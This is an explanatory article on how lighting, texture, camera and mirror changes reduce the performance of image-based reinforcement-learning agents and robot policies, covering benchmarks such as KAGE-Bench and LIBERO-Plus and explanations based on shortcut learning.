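# Visual robustness of deep agents: lighting, appearance and adversarial perturbations

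## What a visual policy is and what counts as a visual shift

Visual robustness is an agent's ability to keep doing its task when the images it receives look different but the task is the same. The agents are robots, simulated bodies and game players controlled by deep neural networks that map pixels to actions. A robot arm that learned to pick up a bowl under white light may miss it under a yellow lamp, even though the bowl is in the same place and the same motion would still work.

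Some researchers change the lights, colours and textures, in simulators or real rooms, and measure how much performance falls. Others compute tiny pixel changes, called adversarial perturbations, that make a particular network choose bad actions. Both groups call what they measure robustness, so it helps to define the terms before comparing their results.

### States, actions and policies

At each step, an agent's environment is in some state s. For a robot arm, the state is the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects around it. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number measuring how well it is doing. The policy π is the rule that picks the action. It may involve chance, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

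The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, in an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The action value Q(s,a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

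Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Agents that work from images don't observe the state directly. They receive an image, the observation o, and their policy is π(a|o). The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) took an 84×84 greyscale image, stacked with the three before it, and returned one Q-value per action. The agent then takes the action with the largest value, except when it explores at random, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for a similar network. The four frames are stacked to make movement visible, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). A single frame shows a ball's position but not its direction.

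### Learning from rewards and learning from demonstrations

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of feedback. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and training adjusts the network towards those that bring more reward. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task, and training reduces the difference between the agent's actions and the expert's. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains the network to predict the expert's action from each image in a demonstration. It is the most widely used approach in robot learning, according to *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026). With either method, the network learns what to extract from the image at the same time as it learns how to act on it.

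Much of the evidence on visual robustness comes from three families of test environment:

- Atari is a collection of old console video games that the agent plays from the screen.
- DeepMind Control, which *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced, is a set of simulated physical tasks with continuous actions, such as making a jointed body walk; *V-Simba* (2026) still uses 18 of them as a test of learning from images.
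- LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction and with demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm remotely, as *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, built on a pretrained vision-language model, that takes images and an instruction and produces actions. OpenVLA, a widely tested example, divides each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 steps and outputs them as if they were words. It learned by imitating more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories. Such models have little left to gain on the standard LIBERO tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% success for its own model and 98.6% for the best known result. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore alters LIBERO by varying the light, the camera, the background and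 four other factors.

### A visual shift as a change of renderer

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) defines a visual shift precisely enough to calculate with. Its two-dimensional platform game is divided into two parts. The first contains the latent state s (where things are), the dynamics (what happens next) and the rewards. The second is the renderer O_ξ(o|s), which gives the probability that state s appears as image o. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for all the visual settings, such as the background picture, the lamps and the colour filters. A visual shift changes ξ to different settings ξ′ and leaves the first part unchanged.

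A visual shift is one of several ways an environment can change. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes environments in which a hidden "context" may alter the starting states, dynamics, rewards or observations. In its driving example, a new road surface changes the dynamics, while weather and time of day change the observations. Rain changes both, because it blurs the picture and lengthens the braking distance, so a driving policy may do worse in the rain for reasons other than its vision.

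A pixel policy does not specify what to do in a state, only what to do given an image. But one can work out what it ends up doing in each state, by listing the images that the state might produce and averaging the policy's choices over them:

π_ξ(a|s) = Σ_o π(a|o) O_ξ(o|s)

With a continuous range of images, the sum becomes an integral. Cherepanov and colleagues call π_ξ the induced state policy. Müller and Montúfar (2021) had already called the same construction the "effective policy" in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*.

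The theorem in *KAGE-Bench* is that running π on images under setting ξ gives the same distribution of states and actions, over the whole episode, as running π_ξ directly on the states of the underlying task M. If J is the expected return and M_ξ is the task seen through renderer ξ, it follows that

J(π; M_ξ) − J(π; M_ξ′) = J(π_ξ; M) − J(π_ξ′; M)

The visual gap, on the left, is the performance one policy loses when the rendering changes. The quantity on the right is the difference in performance between two policies on one unchanged task.

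The proof is short. The renderer samples an image using only the current state, and the policy samples an action using only that image. Averaging over the images gives action probabilities of exactly π_ξ(a|s). The next state depends only on the current state and action, and these dynamics are the same under every ξ. The two processes therefore match at the first step and at every step after it. Anything computed from the states and actions also matches, including return, success rate and distance travelled. Covering these measures is useful in practice because agents in *KAGE-Bench* often kept running forward under changed light but failed to finish.

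This result is almost trivial, but it identifies the source of a drop in performance. If the dynamics and rewards are the same, the drop can only have come from the policy choosing different actions in the same states. The result doesn't predict how large the drop will be or which change in lighting will cause it.

The argument fails if the policy also uses earlier images, because its action then depends on how earlier states happened to look, and no function of the present state alone gives the right probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the four-frame Atari network, though it does apply to the agents that Cherepanov and colleagues trained on single frames. Müller and Montúfar point out that a policy with finite memory becomes memoryless once the memory counts as part of the state. If writing to that memory also counts as part of the action, the enlarged task is again identical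 under every renderer and the identity holds. The induced policy then acts on both the state and the contents of the memory, which is harder to inspect.

### An example with one threshold

Suppose an agent must go to a target on its left or right. Its policy is to go left if the mean brightness of the left half of the image is above 100 (on a scale of 0 to 255), and right otherwise. Under the training lamp, this mean is 120 when the target is on the left and 80 when it is on the right, so the agent always succeeds.

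Dimming the lamp by 30% changes the two values to 84 and 56. Both are below 100, so the agent goes right every time, and if both sides are equally likely, its success falls from 100% to 50%. Although nothing in the room has moved, the induced state policy has changed from "go to the target" to "go right". The visual gap is the 50-point difference in success between these two policies.

The policy fails abruptly. It works perfectly as long as the new lamp gives between about 0.83 and 1.25 times the original light. Below that range it always goes right, and above it always goes left. The dim image still contained all the information the agent needed, since a threshold of 82 would have been correct under both lamps.

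The example also shows why the generalisation gap (training performance minus performance under new conditions) is not enough by itself. An agent that always went right from the start would score 50% under either lamp and have a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about policies that act at random, and they recommend using the gap only to supplement test performance.

The theorem also requires the renderer to draw every image afresh from the state. Suppose a lamp is dim half the time, so that the agent goes left with probability one half when the target is on the left, and suppose the agent needs ten correct choices in a row while the target stays put. If the lamp flickers independently at every step, the agent almost never makes ten correct lefts, and overall success is just over 50%. If the lamp instead keeps one random setting for the whole episode, which violates the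 condition, overall success is 75%, even though the agent's average behaviour in each state is the same.

A lamp whose setting stays fixed during an episode therefore belongs in ξ, and one averages over ξ afterwards. *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (2023) writes the image as g(s,x), where x is a visual factor that can have its own dynamics, like a video playing behind the robot. The theorem covers a moving background like this only if x counts as part of the state.

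### Four problems under one name

"Lighting robustness" can refer to four different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The dimmed lamp above changes the image's appearance but leaves the information intact. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact test for this, which is that each image could have come from only one state, so a perfect decoder from images to states exists. Most of the light changes in LIBERO-Plus probably pass this test. Fei and colleagues vary the light's colour, its direction and the strength of highlights, and they switch shadows on or off. But if a policy must work under several lamps, each image must correspond to only one state across all of them. If the lamp in the example had dimmed by exactly a third, a reading of 80 would have meant "right" under the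 old lamp and "left" under the new one. No rule based on that number alone could be correct under both lamps, so the policy would need something else in the image, such as the brightness of the other half.

Glare and darkness can destroy information. If the lamp in the example is dimmed by 99.9%, the two readings become 0.12 and 0.08, which a camera rounds to zero. No policy can then do better than 50% from the image alone, however good its training. *Reinforcement Learning* uses the term perceptual aliasing for one image that fits many states. An agent can resolve the ambiguity with memory, a second sensor or a move to a better position. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero across the models they tested. LIBERO-Plus has five strengths each of fog and blur, which reduce contrast at first and begin to remove information somewhere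 along that scale.

Moving the camera is a visual shift under the formal definition, since only the renderer changes. Unlike a change in lighting, though, it moves objects to different pixels, so the policy needs a different mapping from image positions to arm movements. The camera changes in LIBERO-Plus are large, placing the camera up to twice as far away and moving it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A single "visual robustness" score that combines these with lighting changes is poor evidence of how well a policy handles lighting.

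The remaining problem is deliberate perturbation, where an attacker uses the policy network to compute the image change. Unlike with a change in lighting, the renderer then depends on the policy, so retraining the network changes which perturbation is worst.

### Shadows, mirrors and coloured targets

Switching shadows off, as LIBERO-Plus does, can change only the scene's appearance or also remove information that the policy needs, depending on the task and the number of cameras. A cast shadow usually just darkens part of the table. But with a single camera, the distance between a gripper and its shadow can be the best available clue to the gripper's height.

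If a mirror hangs behind the table, the image contains two bowls, though the state contains one. Unlike random clutter, the reflection moves whenever the real bowl does. If the mirror's frame is visible, the image still contains the same information about the state, and may contain more, because the mirror shows the far side of the bowl. A policy that reaches for the reflection has failed under a purely visual shift. But if the arm can hit the mirror, the dynamics have also changed, and the shift no longer fits the definition.

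Colour is a nuisance factor only when the task does not depend on it. If the instruction is to pick up the red block and a white block lies beside it, a slight reddish tint in the light leaves the two distinguishable. LIBERO-Plus includes a setting with purely red diffuse light. With no other lamp on, both blocks would reflect the same red and could not be told apart by colour. Repainting the block, by contrast, changes the state or the goal rather than the rendering.

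*KAGE-Bench* includes a filter that rotates every hue by 180 degrees, which turns red into cyan. This should be harmless in its platform game, where the agent's job is to run forward whatever the colours. In a grey room with one red and one cyan block, where the agent must fetch the red one, the same filter makes the blocks swap apparent colours. Each image still corresponds to only one state if the filter is always on or always off. But the filtered view of one arrangement is identical to the unfiltered view of the opposite one, so no single policy can be right both with and without the filter unless something else in the image shows whether it is on.

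## How much lighting and texture changes reduce performance

Changing the lighting or texture can leave a policy's success rate unchanged or reduce it to almost zero. The size of the drop depends on how strong the change is, which images the policy trained on, and how many cameras it has.

In 2019, Juliani and colleagues released an early test called Obstacle Tower, a 3D game in which an agent climbs a tower. They tested agents under lighting and textures that had not appeared in training. Many factors vary together in the game, so it is difficult to tell which one made an agent fail, as Cherepanov and colleagues point out. Later benchmarks often change one factor at a time.

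### A platform game with one change at a time

Cherepanov and colleagues made 34 pairs of visual settings for their platform game and grouped them into six suites. The settings in each pair differ in one visual parameter. Agents train under one setting, and the researchers measure how often they finish the level under both. The agents learn with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and use a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The researchers repeat the training ten times for each pair, with different random seeds.

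| What changes | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, new setting | Share of success lost | Share of distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Added lamps | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
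| Image filters | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |

Lamps and filters reduce the success rate the most. Adding four lamps to the scene lowered it from 89% to 4%. A brightness filter lowered it from 90% to 4%, and rotating every hue by 180 degrees lowered it from 86% to 1%.

These averages depend on which parameters the researchers chose, so they don't measure the typical effect of a change in lighting. The researchers tried many parameters, then chose pairs that ranged from harmless to severe. Results also vary widely within a suite. Agents trained on a black background finished 90% of the time there but only 7% of the time on a purple one. Agents trained with a photograph as the background finished 94% of the time, and still finished 85% of the time when another photograph replaced it.

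The figures are also optimistic, because the researchers took each run's best score at any point in training, separately for each setting. Someone deploying the agent would have to pick one version of it without knowing the new lighting, and could easily do worse. In the training column, a figure such as 70% usually means that about seven of the ten runs learned the game and three never did, which fits the spread that the researchers report.

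### Why return can hide a failure to finish

The reward in this game increases when the agent covers new ground and decreases when it jumps, when it stands still and with each time step. Finishing brings no bonus, so an agent that stops just short of the finish gets nearly all the reward available for distance.

Agents often covered most of the distance but still failed. When a filter removed all colour from the image, they covered 436 of the 490 units to the finish on average, but their success rate fell from 100% to 2%. Random colour jitter raised the average distance from 407 to 421 units, while the success rate fell from 80% to 7%.

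Average return can also rank one condition below another even though its agents finish more often. Under strong image noise, agents had an average return of −369 and finished 13% of the time. In one of the appearance pairs, agents under their own training conditions had a worse return, −442, but finished 60% of the time. The worse return probably comes from a few runs in which the agent never learned the game and accumulated penalties. This is why Cherepanov and colleagues report distance and success as well as return.

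### Robot arms in altered scenes

Fei and colleagues ran the same kind of test on robot policies. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, varies the light, background textures, camera viewpoint, layout of the objects, arm's starting pose, wording of the instruction and noise in the image. The full set has 10,030 altered tasks, according to *HOG-WAM* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Fei and colleagues tested released versions of ten models, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe and a second camera on the robot's wrist, and π0 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

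| Model | Unaltered | New light | New background | New camera viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 16.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four task suites | 97.6% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 57.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 15.8% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 66.4% |
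| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 50.5% | 4.0% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 4.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 58.3% |

On average, the ten models lost 30 percentage points under new lighting, 23 with new backgrounds and 62 from new camera viewpoints. Every model did worse under a new viewpoint than under new lighting. The losses from lighting varied widely, from 6 points to 72.

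OpenVLA-OFT lost more performance when the lighting changed than when the background changed, but the version trained on all four task suites lost more when the background changed. So even a change in the mix of training tasks can reverse which of the two hurts performance more.

### The wrist camera and the black-frame test

Fei and colleagues credit the wrist camera for much of the resistance to lighting changes. Without it, new lighting lowers OpenVLA-OFT's performance by 27.1 points instead of 11.3.

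Fei and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the fixed camera's images with black frames and leaving the wrist camera's images unchanged. Three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, far more often than with every camera blacked out. They conclude that new lighting mainly alters the fixed camera's view, while the wrist camera's close-up view stays stable enough to guide the arm.

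The test shows that the wrist view is useful by itself, but not that the lamps leave it unchanged. Checking the second point would require changing the light in one camera's image at a time.

The wrist camera can't be the whole explanation. OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, lost 72.1 points, but OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera lost only 27.1. That 45-point difference must come from training or design. Fei and colleagues write that models with only a fixed camera often lose more than 60 points to lighting. In their table, this is true of OpenVLA, but Nora lost 56.9 points and WorldVLA 49.7.

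### Scores in late 2026

The best recent models' performance barely drops under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus. In the results that *ΔWAM* collects, π0.5, the successor to π0, scores 96.9% both on the unaltered tasks and under new lighting, 94.6% with new backgrounds, and 75.4% with new camera viewpoints. ABot-M0 scores 98.6% on the unaltered tasks, 96.2% under new lighting, and 60.4% with new viewpoints. The best models' scores under this benchmark's lighting changes are therefore now too close to tell the models apart, though their scores still differ clearly under its camera changes.

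Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Fei and colleagues report that π0 scores 79.6% under new lighting and 15.8% under new viewpoints. *ΔWAM* lists 85.0% and 13.8% for the same tests, as well as a rerun with 89.3% and 61.0%. Fast-WAM, a policy that learns to predict future video as well as actions, scores 51.5% over the whole benchmark in *ΔWAM* and 74.5% in the tests by Dong and colleagues. The benchmark has thousands of altered tasks, so gaps this large can't be due to chance. They probably come from differences in fine-tuning or image processing, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

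Dong and colleagues also found small losses on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Fast-WAM succeeded 92.1% of the time on clean images, 90.9% on darkened ones and 89.2% under a warm colour filter. Random noise reduced success more, to 78.9%.

These changes are mild. The darkened images keep 71% of their original intensity, and the warm filter raises red by 5% and lowers blue by 8%. In addition, 500 of the 550 demonstrations per task came from scenes with randomised conditions. The agents in KAGE-Bench trained under one fixed setting and then faced much stronger filters, so their collapse does not contradict Fast-WAM's stability.

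### Two rankings that seem to disagree

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that the three most damaging changes for simulated robot arms were to lighting, the colour of the target object and the presence of distracting objects. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that lighting was one of the easier changes for a real robot to handle.

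Pumacay and colleagues tested policies on 20 simulated tasks under 14 kinds of change. They trained the policies on 100 demonstrations per task in unaltered scenes. For the lighting test, they drew a random colour, at no more than half the maximum intensity, and applied it to all three lamps around the scene.

Xie and colleagues used a mobile robot trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations to pick up a named object. They shone bright LED lamps with coloured filters on the workspace, which produced new hues and shadows.

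The disagreement mostly disappears in the detailed results. Two of the trained policies in *THE COLOSSEUM* succeed only about 3% of the time in unaltered scenes, so a handful of episodes can decide the ranking of what makes them worse, and that ranking means very little. PerAct, which turns the camera images into a 3D grid before choosing an action, succeeds often enough for a comparison. The table compares its average success over the 20 tasks with that of Xie's robot.

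| Condition | PerAct, simulated | Xie's robot, real |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.5% | 91.7% |
| New background | 33.5% | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 29.1% | 83.3% |
| New distracting objects | 27.1% | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| New camera position | 36.3% | 45.8% |

Apart from the camera, the order is the same in both columns. PerAct is hardly affected by the camera's position because it rebuilds the scene in 3D first. Without one of the worst problems, lighting ranks higher for PerAct even though it is no more harmful. A factor's rank always depends on how strongly the researchers varied it and which other factors they tested.

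New lighting still reduced PerAct's successes somewhat more than the real robot's, by 16% compared with 9%. But the real-robot figure is uncertain, because it fits a difference of only two successes in 24 trials (20 instead of the 22 expected with no loss). Pumacay and colleagues trained each model only once, and their results for single tasks vary widely. Under new lighting, the success rate of a policy called RVT fell from 84% to 32% at putting a basketball through a hoop, but rose from 80% to 96% at closing a box.

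The remaining difference is more likely due to training than to simulation. Xie and colleagues found lighting among the easier factors in simulation as well as on a real robot, so simulation alone can't explain the difference. They trained their simulated policies on demonstrations under several lighting conditions, and their real robot's policy on images with random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. PerAct's demonstrations all had the same lighting.

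Xie and colleagues also covered the table with patterned paper in one test and put the same paper on the wall behind it in another. The success rate was 52.8% with the paper on the table and 88.9% with it on the wall. A pattern seems to do much more harm directly under the objects than behind them, but the training data may explain part of the difference, since it contained many different backgrounds and only three tables.

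### Whether the simulated losses appear on real arms

Pumacay and colleagues checked their simulation against a real robot arm. They trained one PerAct policy on real demonstrations of four tasks and another on simulated versions of the same tasks. Under coloured light, which came from a spotlight in the real tests, the two policies' success rates differed by less than 5 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the simulated lighting test is realistic for PerAct.

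They also report a strong correlation between simulated and real results under new lighting, with an R² of at least 0.74. This is weaker evidence because each data point is a run on one task. If some tasks were harder than others both in simulation and in the real world, the correlation would be high regardless of the lighting's effect.

The researchers also compared realistic cluttered scenes, such as a workbench, with matching combinations of controlled changes. They describe an R² of 0.75 for one combination and 0.83 for another as significant correlation. But R² is the square of the correlation, so it doesn't show the sign, and both correlations are negative in the figures they list. Trials with higher success in one kind of scene were paired with lower success in the other. With five trials per scene, these correlations are probably noise, and they don't support the simulation.

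### A darker room and an almost unchanged image

Real cameras add another complication because they adjust to the light. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, tested four policies on an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The policies had learned from the same 50 demonstrations to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Each made ten attempts in normal light (about 520 lux) and ten in dim light (about 45 lux).

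The policies succeeded 20 times out of 40 in normal light and 19 out of 40 in dim light. No policy gained or lost more than one success.

This is because the recorded images darkened much less than the room. The room light fell 11.5-fold, but average pixel values fell only 3% in the front camera's image and 19% in the wrist camera's. Pixel values aren't proportional to light, and in terms of light the images were about 7% and 38% darker. Both cameras had automatic exposure and white balance switched on, and they most likely compensated by collecting light for longer or amplifying the signal.

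Automatic exposure would also have fixed the left-right agent in the earlier example, because brightening the whole image by the correct factor restores the agent's original readings. But it scales every part of the image equally, so it can't correct for a lamp that lights only one side of the scene or remove a hard shadow.

So Cowling's result is about the camera and the policy together, and it doesn't show that any of the four policies can handle dark images. The experiment also has several other limits:

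- There were only ten attempts per policy and lighting condition. A fall from 70% to 40% would show up as significant with a probability of just 12%.
- Over all four policies, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 19. Cowling puts the probability of a loss of 10 points or more at 19%.
- There was no control with the exposure locked, so the role of automatic exposure is an inference from the images and the settings.
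- The two conditions ran on different days. Dim light also meant screened daylight instead of lamps, so its colour and direction changed along with its strength.

In normal light, the front camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training images, although a light meter gave about the same reading as during training. In dim light, the colours closely matched the training images. Measuring the room's brightness would therefore have wrongly identified dim light as the unfamiliar condition.

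Cowling suggests that cameras may explain part of the difference between simulated and real results, since a simulator usually changes the image directly. That is plausible for overall brightness, but it can't explain why lighting was an easy factor in the simulated tests by Xie and colleagues, which involved no real camera.

### Mirrors

Mirrors, which show false copies of real objects, are much harder for robots to handle than dim lighting. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built RoboDojo-Mirror, a set of eight simulated tasks with one upright mirror beside the workspace, two upright mirrors, or a mirrored tabletop. They tested four robot policies and GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that controls the arm by calling motion tools.

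| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

An upright mirror is also a physical obstacle, so these losses aren't all visual. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the upright-mirror tests for WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with plain panels of the same shape. In 120 matched pairs of trials, WALL-OSS failed with two mirrors but succeeded with two panels 25 times, and the reverse happened twice.

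By those counts, two plain panels lower WALL-OSS's success rate from 67.5% to about 34%, and two mirrors lower it to 15.0%. Awomo-0.5 falls from 60.8% to about 39% with plain panels and to 6.7% with mirrors. A single plain panel lowers WALL-OSS's success rate to about 26%, and replacing it with a mirror takes away only about 4 more points. Reflections clearly reduce success when there are two mirrors, but much of the loss comes from putting any panel near the workspace.

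The mirrored tabletop is a cleaner test because it changes only the table's finish, not its position or size, so the shift is almost purely visual. All five policies succeeded less often with it, and three had their worst results there.

On three of the tasks, the mirrored table cut VPP2's success from 97.8% to 4.4% through failed grasps. The gripper closed and lifted without the target in 95.6% of episodes with the mirrored table and in none without it. GPT-6 Astra's success on the same tasks stayed at 33.3%, but its rate of empty lifts doubled from 13.3% to 26.7%, so grasping can get worse even when the success rate doesn't change.

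The problem also appears on real robots. Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 and Fast-WAM on a real arm, with 40 trials per model in each condition. On the mirrored tabletop, π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% to 27.5%, and Fast-WAM's from 60.0% to 10.0%. Both had stacked blocks in 80% of trials on the ordinary table, but neither succeeded in any trial on the mirrored one. π0.5's performance had not dropped under LIBERO-Plus's new lighting, so a high score there doesn't guarantee that a policy can handle reflections.

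### What a sound test holds fixed and reports

A test of lighting should change only the light and keep the task, starting positions and policy version the same. If the change adds an object to the scene, such as a mirror, the test also needs a control object of the same shape.

Cowling recommends locking the exposure at the value used in training to test whether the policy itself tolerates darker images. Leaving automatic exposure on makes sense when testing whether the whole robot works in a dim room. For both tests, the camera settings should stay the same from recording the demonstrations to running the test, even if a setting looks wrong. Cowling's front camera, for example, had its flicker filter set for 60 Hz mains in a country that uses 50 Hz, but changing it would have made the test images differ from the training images.

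A report of the results should then include:

- success in both conditions, and not just the difference between them, with the number of trials;
- the camera's exposure, gain and white balance, and how the brightness and colour of the test images compare with the training images;
- what lighting and textures the training images contained, including any random changes to their colours;
- results at several strengths of the change, since a single strength can make the same policy look robust or fragile.

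Running enough trials is the hardest requirement to meet with real robots. A test needs roughly 200 independent trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%. Cowling accidentally ran one policy twice in dim light, ten minutes apart. The policy succeeded seven times out of ten each time, but the two runs had the same outcome at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as chance would produce.

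## Why policies depend on incidental appearance

The usual explanation for these losses is shortcut learning. During training, a policy comes to rely on features of the image that work there but have no lasting connection to the task. The argument has four steps:

1. Many different functions of the image earn full reward in training.
2. Some of them use nuisance factors that happened to stay constant, or to predict the right action, in the training images.
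3. The training objective gives these functions the same score as the others.
4. Networks often learn whichever cue is easier to extract.

If all four steps are true, ordinary training can produce a policy that performs perfectly in training and fails under new lighting. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

### Many policies fit the same training images

For the left-right agent, any brightness threshold between 80 and 120 gives a perfect score in training. Only thresholds between 80 and 84, a tenth of that range, also work when the lamp is dimmed, and nothing in the bright images favors them over the rest.

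Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, built a general version of this problem. Observational overfitting is their name for an agent fitting itself to properties of the image that are irrelevant to how the environment works. They write the image as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f(s) is the part that looks the same in every level of a game, such as the player's character and the monsters. The part g_θ(s), such as the background, looks different in each level θ, and h combines the two. Both parts depend on the state s, so within one level the background alone can reveal where the agent is.

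Their simplest case is a linear control problem in which the best action is a fixed matrix P times the state. The state has 100 numbers. A matrix W turns it into 100 useful features, and a second matrix W_θ, which is different in each level, turns it into 1,000 background features. Multiplying either set of features by the transpose of its matrix recovers the state exactly. For any number α, the policy

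a = αPWᵀf(s) + (1 − α)PW_θᵀg_θ(s)

therefore takes the best action in every state of that level. With α = 1 it ignores the background and works in all levels. With α = 0 it uses only the background, and in a new level its matrix no longer fits.

More varied training makes a policy less likely to depend on the background. In the linear problem, a policy that uses the 1,000 background features can fit up to ten levels perfectly, but once an eleventh is added, generally only the policy that ignores those features fits them all. A deep network is far more flexible, so it could probably fit many more levels while still using the background.

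### Cues that predict and cues that stay constant

Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding horizontal progress, and then tested them on 11 new levels. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agents highlighted the scoreboard and timer, along with clouds and background textures. Because the game is deterministic, the timer is correlated with progress through a level, which gives agents a shortcut. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points.

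Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard therefore did some harm, but most of the gap between 5,000 points in training and 1,250 in testing remained. The test levels also had new terrain, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap had visual causes.

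Unlike a timer, which predicts progress, a lamp that never changes has no predictive value. A policy can still depend on the lamp because what it measures, such as the brightness of one region, depends on both the lamp's strength and an object's position. The Sonic result is about predictive cues, so it supports the explanation for lighting only by analogy. The plain backgrounds in KAGE-Bench are closer to the lighting case. Agents trained on a constant black background mostly failed on a purple one, even though the black background carried no information about the state.

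### The optimiser has preferences even if the objective does not

In the linear problem every value of α earns the same training reward, so the third step holds for the objective. But gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, tends to reach some equally good solutions rather than others. This is called implicit regularisation. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent started with all weights at zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

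Here, a preference for small weights produces a policy that takes half of its action from the background, because the sum of squared weights is proportional to α² + (1 − α)², which is smallest at α = ½. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent can't remove the background component, and some generalisation gap must follow. In the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of background features.

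The design of the network also matters. Adding linear layers or making them wider reduced the gap, although neither change lets the policy represent any new function. So two networks with the same objective and the same range of possible policies can differ in how much they use the background.

Song and colleagues also point out that penalizing the weights on the background inputs would trivially solve their toy problem. This works because they know which inputs are background. In a camera image, the same pixels record both the bowl and the light falling on it, so a penalty on those inputs would not isolate the lighting.

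### When the shortcut scores better

Imitation learning can even reward a policy for relying on an incidental cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that brakes only when the light is on will match most of the recorded actions, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it does.

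"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested whether extra information can make an imitation policy worse by showing the expert's previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games, and by adding it to the state in two simpler control tasks. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Without the extra information, policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations increased. With it, they needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the policies given the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse.

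Suppose an expert repeats its last action 95% of the time, and each frame displays that last action. A policy that copies the displayed action will match the expert on 95% of the recorded steps. When the policy plays, however, the frame displays the policy's own last action, so it repeats its first move forever.

De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one without, but it covered 145 units of distance compared with 269 and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio means little.

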